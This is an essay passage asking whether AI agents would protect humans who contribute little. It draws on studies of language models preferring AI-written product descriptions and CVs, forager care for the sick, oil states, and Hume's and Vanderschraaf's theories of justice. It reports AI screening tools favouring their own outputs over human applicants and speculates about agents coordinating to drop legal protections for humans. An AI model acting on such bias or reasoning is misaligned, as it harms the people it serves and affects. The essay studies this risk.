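In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI systems already prefer the work of other AIs. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of products from 109 advertisements on a shopping website and new abstracts for 100 scientific papers. They then asked several models to choose between the original and AI-written versions, showing each model every pair in both orders. The models were told to pick a product, or a paper for a literature review, rather than the better text. Human research assistants also chose between the versions, without knowing who had written what.

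This table shows how often each chose the version written by GPT-4:

| Chooser | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53% | 52% |
| Human research assistants | 28% | 60% |

Most of the models strongly preferred products that GPT-4 had described, while people preferred the ones humans had described. Laurito and colleagues call this implicit discrimination against humans. The models preferred GPT-3.5's product descriptions less strongly, in 52 to 79% of cases. Laurito and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the papers, because people also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, which may have been better.

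The human comparison is weak because only a few research assistants took part, and they weren't real shoppers. Some models also tended to choose whichever product came first, and GPT-4 did so about 75% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this bias from creating a false preference, but the bias can still make a real preference look smaller. Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds* reports that the later, peer-reviewed version found the same pattern for film summaries. The researchers also warned of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for AI help with their writing to have a chance of being chosen by AI buyers.

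A similar bias appears in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang) tested whether models that screen job applicants favour CVs that resemble their own writing. A summary on the research site Feedbagel, *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones*, puts the preference for the model's own version of a CV at 67 to 82% across major models. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who did not.

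According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, the screening models favoured CVs they had written themselves over those written by rival models and by people. This looks more like a preference for the familiar than solidarity among AIs. If agents divided themselves by model family in this way, the division between humans and AIs would be one of several. By the reasoning about law, that would make it harder for AIs to unite against humans, though humans would still be outsiders to every family.

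People can also get around a preference for style by having a model rewrite their text. The models weren't told who wrote the texts in either experiment, so neither experiment tested how a model would treat a partner it knew to be human. The experiments also didn't test whether a model would think worse of an agent that had mistreated someone. An AI buyer could prefer AI-written advertisements and still refuse to deal with a seller known for cheating people.

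### Who rates AI agents

Records that agents could use to judge each other are beginning to appear. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry where an agent's clients can leave feedback. Clients appear there as blockchain addresses, so other agents could see that a client was dissatisfied but couldn't tell from the address alone whether the client was human. Moltbook, a social site that opened in January 2026, let AI agents post and vote on one another's posts while people watched, but the votes didn't rate how agents had treated anyone.

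A registry based on clients' ratings would also miss cases where an agent treats other people badly on a client's behalf. To record conduct towards humans in general, a registry would have to accept complaints from suppliers, workers and bystanders. It would then need some way to reject false complaints, since anyone could file them to ruin the reputation of a competitor's agent.

An agent's reputation would depend on how a registry combines ratings as well as on who gives them. Suppose an agent gets 5 out of 5 from AI clients and 1 from human clients, and other agents deal only with agents that average at least 4. The agent averages 4.2 and passes if a fifth of its ratings come from humans, but averages 3.4 and fails if two-fifths do. As agents did more business with each other, human ratings would count for less in the average even if people were just as unhappy. Separate averages for humans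 and AIs would keep the bad treatment visible, but would also make it easy for agents to ignore the human score.

Researchers could adapt Tateishi and Imada's experiment to find out which rule current models apply. The donors and recipients would be humans and AIs instead of fans of Klee and Kandinsky, and models would rate each donor from 0 to 100. The models would also choose whom to work with on a task that affected their own results, because the human participants' ratings in the original experiment didn't match their choices. If a model marked an agent down by 20 points for refusing a deserving AI but by only 2 for refusing a deserving human, it would already be close to applying the narrow rule.

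## How human societies treat people who give little in return

An AI agent that helped people who could never repay it would be doing something people often do for each other. Most societies feed and nurse at least some members who are too old, ill or disabled to give much back. If people helped only to get something in return, many of these members would go without care, because those who most need help are often least able to repay it (the banker's paradox). The cases where people help anyway, and those where they stop, give some idea of what AI agents might do.

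### Help for the sick among foragers

The Ache of eastern Paraguay lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the mid-1970s. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000) studied an Ache settlement of 117 people. They recorded 380 occasions on which people shared food, and asked 50 adults about the last time they had been so hurt that they had to stay in bed. Thirty-nine described such an episode, usually lasting a few days. On average, 2.4 people had given them food, 1.7 of them from outside the nuclear family.

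Among the Ache, people who normally gave away a large share of what they produced got more food from more people when they were ill. The share mattered more than the amount, and being productive did little by itself to attract help. Three highly productive people kept about 15% of their food, which was stingy by Ache standards, and gave away an average of 43 kilograms each during the study. Twelve less productive people kept about 5% and gave away an average of 10 kilograms each. The twelve received more help when they were ill, although a neighbour who wanted the most food in future would have done better to help the three first.

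The comparison is weak evidence because it rests on three people. Some of the illnesses also happened before the researchers began recording who shared, so people may have shared more because they expected to fall ill. Two people had been ill for much longer than the rest, one for two months and one for four years. Both were generous, and each named nine people who had fed them, the most anyone named. Nobody knows whether as many people would have fed a stingy neighbour.

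Help also varied with status. Women over 35 named an average of 1.7 givers, compared with 3.4 for men under 35. The researchers could interview only people who had survived. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, who worked on the study, had earlier recorded that when the Ache still lived in the forest, they sometimes left behind or killed old people who could not keep up.

Help can last much longer than a few days. Sugiyama (2004), in *Patterns of Shiwiar Health Insults*, collected data on childhood illness and injury among the Shiwiar, who forage and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. About half of the people whose length of disability was known had suffered an illness or injury likely to kill them without prolonged care. More than 80% were born after a parent had survived such an episode, and more than 90% after a parent or grandparent had. Most of these people would probably not exist if nobody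 had nursed a parent or grandparent. But the patients were young, and a child who recovers can be useful for decades. The figures show that people will do a lot for someone who may recover, which is easier to explain than care for someone who won't.

Gurven has noted that researchers have reached little agreement on whether foragers share food because they expect food in return, because refusing is too much trouble, or because sharing shows off their abilities.

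### Reasons to help someone who can't repay

People have several reasons to help, and only some of them depend on what the other person can do later:

| Reason to help | Must the person be useful later? | What it would take for AIs to help humans |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | In theory, yes | AIs that treat humans as family |
| Insurance | No, if the helper might need the same help | AIs that expect to need rescuing |
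| Repaying past help | No | AIs that honour debts nobody can collect |
| Law | No | Courts that AIs obey |
| Sympathy | No | AIs that care how people fare |

Biologists explain help within families with a rule William Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, b is the number of offspring gained, and c is the number lost. For a parent and child, r is 1/2, so a parent gains by giving up one future child to save three. If a dying aunt will have no more children and can't help anyone else in the family, b is zero. Families nurse her anyway, because affection doesn't follow the rule exactly. AIs share no genes with people. A model trained on human writing picks up much of human culture, but its copies would spread just as well if the writers were gone.

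Insurance gives people another reason to help those who give little in return. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) describes how workers in some British working-class communities before the welfare state took up collections for anyone too sick or injured to work. Each had reason to pay in because they might be next. Foragers have the same reason to help. Gurven and colleagues report that Ache adults were ill on about 6.5% of days over three months, and that the Efe of central Africa complained of some ailment on more than one day in five. An AI agent that keeps backup copies and can rent spare hardware may rarely need rescuing. In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs do help humans as insurance against failures, but only because humans can repair them.

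Someone who repays past help doesn't need the other person to be useful again. But an agent that considers only future gains has no reason to repay, because it keeps the help it received even if it refuses. People often repay out of gratitude, or because others would think badly of them if they didn't. The generous Ache may have benefited from both motives.

Law can secure help for people nobody likes or needs. Sugden notes that every parish in eighteenth-century Britain had to support its destitute residents through a local property tax. Such laws last because enough powerful people want them, and many of those people can imagine being poor or old. Pensioners can also vote. Hanson hopes that robots would let humans live off what they own, as retirees do, but this also depends on the robots having their own reasons to keep the law.

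Sympathy doesn't depend on getting anything back, and even slight sympathy could be enough to support people if AI made the economy much larger. At $24 a day, the figure used earlier for what a person needs to live on, supporting eight billion people would take about $70 trillion a year, roughly two-thirds of what the world now produces. If output doubled ten times, the same support would take about 0.06% of it. An agent that cared very slightly about people could afford that. But the land and energy people used might also be worth far more to the agent by then, and it would have to value their welfare above those as well. Sympathy between humans is also uneven, as the treatment of older Ache women shows.

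### Whether AIs would owe humans for making them

One version of the repayment argument is that AIs would owe humans for having made them, as children are often thought to owe their parents. In 1979 the philosopher Jane English argued that grown children owe their parents nothing as repayment, because they never asked for the sacrifices, and that what they do for their parents should come from friendship. If she was right, AIs that never asked to exist would owe nothing for being made. Developers also build AI systems to sell their work, so a system that has earned back its training cost might reasonably consider any debt repaid.

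The debt would also be owed to particular people. Engineers designed the systems, investors paid for them, and millions of others wrote the text used to train them. Someone who did none of these things could claim a share only if the debt were owed to humanity as a whole.

Even if AIs accepted the debt, humans couldn't collect it, because they couldn't take back what they had given. Other AIs might enforce it if they stood to gain. Suppose AIs build their own successors, and a norm develops of supporting makers once they are obsolete. An agent loses 1 by supporting its makers and gains 3 from being supported later, or 2.7 if it values later gains at 90% of immediate ones. The agent then has reason to support its human makers if neglecting them would raise the chance that its own successors neglect it by more than 1/2.7, or about 37 percentage points. But its successors might decide that the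 norm began with the first AIs to build other AIs and never covered humans.

### When people became less necessary

Richard White's history *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how French officials and traders dealt with the Native peoples around the Great Lakes from the mid-seventeenth century. The French needed them as fur suppliers and as allies against the British. Neither side could dictate to the other, so they developed customs that both accepted, and French governors gave presents and settled disputes. After France lost Canada, the British commander Jeffery Amherst cut back the presents, since no rival was competing for these allies. In 1763 several peoples attacked British forts in Pontiac's War, and the British went back to giving presents.

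Native peoples regained some of their importance while Britain and the United States were rivals in the region. After the War of 1812, the United States no longer had to compete with anyone for their support, and it wanted their land for settlers. In the 1830s it forced many Native people to move west of the Mississippi.

Native peoples were hurt by the arrival of large numbers of settlers as well as by losing their place as allies, so they became less useful and less able to resist at the same time. The events of 1763 help a little in separating the effects of these two changes. The British needed their Native partners less and treated them worse, then changed course when those partners showed they could still do damage. This suggests that humans who were no longer useful to AI agents could still be protected for a while if mistreating them was dangerous. Rivalry could also protect humans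 if several groups of AIs wanted their support against each other.

States that get much of their revenue from oil or minerals, which political scientists call rentier states, are a second case. A government that depends on taxing its people's work has reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them, while one that can pay its officials and soldiers from oil sales has less reason to. In 2001 Michael Ross compared countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over long periods, including the years before they became dependent on resources, and found no general tendency for resources to make them more authoritarian.

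*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments and firms that earned their income from AI would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, much as some oil states have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and participation. As AI replaces these, the systems could gradually stop meeting people's needs, even if no AI rebels. The changes could also reinforce each other, for example if firms with automated income used it to influence laws.

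In both arguments, the party that stops needing people can be a firm or government run by humans. People who controlled AI systems could then neglect everyone else, even if the AIs did exactly what they were told.

Norway is the best-known exception among oil states. It had been a democracy for decades when companies found large amounts of oil in its waters in 1969. It saves most of the revenue in a national fund and spends only a small part each year. This supports the idea that institutions can survive a windfall if they are strong before it arrives. But Norway still taxes its residents heavily and needs them to staff its hospitals, schools and most of its industry, so its experience doesn't show whether its institutions would last if the state did not need its people's work.

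Kuwait and Qatar are another kind of exception. Their citizens pay no income tax on their wages and get free schooling and health care, while foreign workers, who do most of the work, have far fewer rights. Citizens are treated better despite doing less of the work because they belong to the state and because rulers have more to fear from their discontent. People who did little work could similarly live well alongside AI if they kept the status of citizens, but they could fare much worse in an economy that treated AIs, rather than people, as its citizens.

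### Hume's weaker creatures

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a species living among humans that was rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never make people suffer for mistreating it. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures could own nothing except by permission, and human compassion would be the only limit on what people did to them. He reasoned that rules of property exist because they are useful to those who keep them, and the strong would suffer no inconvenience from denying them to such weak creatures.

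*Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume's creatures can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their position. They have the feelings that might lead them to claim a right, but their masters can disregard those feelings. Humans facing much stronger AIs could be in the same position without becoming any less intelligent.

Hume also considered beings that could survive and reproduce entirely alone, and thought they would have no use for justice. An AI population that ran its own mines and chip factories would be in nearly the same position toward humans, though its members would still need rules among themselves.

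Hume then compared the imagined species with real people. He wrote that Europeans in America were so much stronger than Native Americans that they were tempted to see them as such creatures, and abandoned justice and even humanity. Yet Native Americans could and did resist, so the strong may act on the belief that others are powerless before it is true. Hume also thought men in every country had enough combined strength to deny women property, but that women commonly broke up this alliance by winning men over. Weak parties can thus gain rights if some of the strong side with them. AIs might divide in the same way if some had close ties to people.

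A duty to treat someone gently can be as strong as a duty of justice. Sugden argues that in Hume's earlier *Treatise*, a father's duty to his children is as strict as a debtor's duty to repay, though the two duties have different sources. In practice, however, the stronger side decides what counts as gentle, and the weaker side has no agreed rule to appeal to when it is treated harshly.

### Gauthier's limit and Buchanan's objection

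The philosopher David Gauthier accepted a similar limit in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He based morality on constraints that self-interested people would accept for mutual benefit, and Sugden quotes his admission that such a morality leaves out animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth. Critics raise the Vulnerability Objection, which holds that a theory of justice is flawed if it gives people nothing because they are too ill or disabled to contribute.

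Allen Buchanan objected in 1990 that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how others organise cooperation. Someone who can't climb stairs may be unable to work in a building with steps but able to work in one with ramps. The choice between the two buildings can be unjust, and a theory under which only contributors count takes that choice for granted. Eriksson (2022) gives similar examples in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* but adds that self-interested people would pay for the ramps only if the extra work was worth more to them than the expense. If AI agents organised production around speeds and formats that people can't follow, as Patel expects firms to do, they would turn people into non-contributors. Buchanan's argument gives people a reason to complain about this but doesn't give a self-interested agent a reason to change it.

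### Vanderschraaf's conditions

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replied that the objection depends on an assumption he calls the Contribution Requirement, that a just society owes benefits only to those who contribute. He argued that a theory of mutual advantage can drop it. In his later book *Strategic Justice*, he sets four conditions for a system of rules of this kind, which Eriksson summarises. Applied to AIs and humans, they come out as follows:

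1. **The parties' interests partly conflict.** AIs and people would meet this condition, since both need land and energy.
2. **Everyone who follows the rules does better than if nobody did.** Many AI agents of similar strength would gain from rules that prevented a free-for-all. An agent stronger than all the others together might not.
3. **Each party expects to end up worse off if it breaks the rules, because others will stop holding back towards it.** If humans could do nothing to an agent that mistreated them, it would have to expect this response from other AIs.
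4. **Each party expects that if it follows the rules, others will follow them towards it.** People would need some evidence of how AIs behaved when nobody could punish them.

None of these conditions requires everyone who benefits to contribute. Sugden's simplified version of Vanderschraaf's model, based on the workers' collections, illustrates how such rules could work. A scheme has ten members, and in each round one of them, chosen at random, falls ill. Each other member who is able to contribute can give up 1 to provide the sick person with a benefit of 3. Members help only someone in good standing. Anyone who refuses a required contribution loses good standing until they next make one. Some members can never contribute, and they always keep good standing.

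Suppose k members can contribute and there is a 0.9 chance of another round. Refusing once saves a person 1, but they may fall ill before regaining good standing, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 3(k − 1)/(10 − 0.9).

| Members who can never contribute | Expected loss from refusing once | Contributor's net gain per round if all receive help | Net gain if only contributors receive help |
|---|---|---|---|
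| 0 | 2.67 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.6 |

Even if half the members can never contribute, each of the others does better by helping everyone than by refusing. If six members can never contribute, the others do better by refusing, and the scheme fails. Vanderschraaf is therefore right that self-interested people can sustain help for those who give nothing, provided there are not too many of them.

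The last column shows Eriksson's objection that whenever some members can't contribute, the others would gain more from a scheme that excluded them. There was the same gap between the wide and narrow rules for AI agents' reputations. Eriksson argues that contributors choosing rules for their own advantage would choose the narrower scheme, as long as they could identify those who will never contribute. Permanently and severely disabled people are usually easy to identify, and AIs would find it easy to identify humans.

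Vanderschraaf's model pairs people at random and gives one of them a good to share. The other is either active, and able to destroy the good if the offer is unfair, or inactive and unable to do anything. People who are sometimes inactive themselves have a reason to include inactive partners. Even someone who always had to share with inactive people would benefit from a rule of sharing equally with everyone, if they were inactive more than about 29% of the time themselves. A person who lives to 80, with 16 years of childhood and 10 of frail old age, is inactive for about a third of their life. An AI agent that was almost never inactive would gain nothing from the rule if it always had to share with inactive partners.

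Eriksson also considers whether people who seem unable to contribute do so in ways others overlook. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, proposed that disabled people contribute by trusting others, which raises the level of trust in society. Eriksson replies that anyone can be trusting. Another suggestion is that vulnerable people offer love and care, but then their survival would depend on making a provider feel loved, and the provider could mistreat them without fear of losing anything. People who lived by keeping AI agents company could be in the same position. A third suggestion is that everybody contributes by obeying the law, but others would give a person in return only what it was worth to them to avoid the harm that person could do. People could therefore expect less from AIs for keeping the peace as AIs became harder to harm.

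*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the claim that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable from the claims that it only might and that it probably won't. Vanderschraaf's model answers the first by showing one way it could, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Vanderschraaf thinks the real danger for the theory is that it includes too much, since rules without a Contribution Requirement might also have to cover embryos and some animals. If conventions can protect almost anything, humans have no special claim on them, and AI agents could settle on rules that protect each other but not people.

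Sugden doubts that the vulnerable would be part of the original bargain, since two farmers would not start exchanging help if one could never give any. He thinks a scheme among contributors could later expand to include them. People used to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute might easily come to read it as "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can". Once everyone expects this, they resent those who refuse, and bystanders share the resentment.

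AI agents would start under laws that already protect people who contribute nothing. As with the wide rule for reputations, they could gain by dropping that protection only if they did so together, just as drivers have to switch sides of the road together. Sweden's drivers switched overnight in 1967 because the government could tell everyone when to do it. Agents that run on the same model or read the same messages might be able to coordinate the change without a government.
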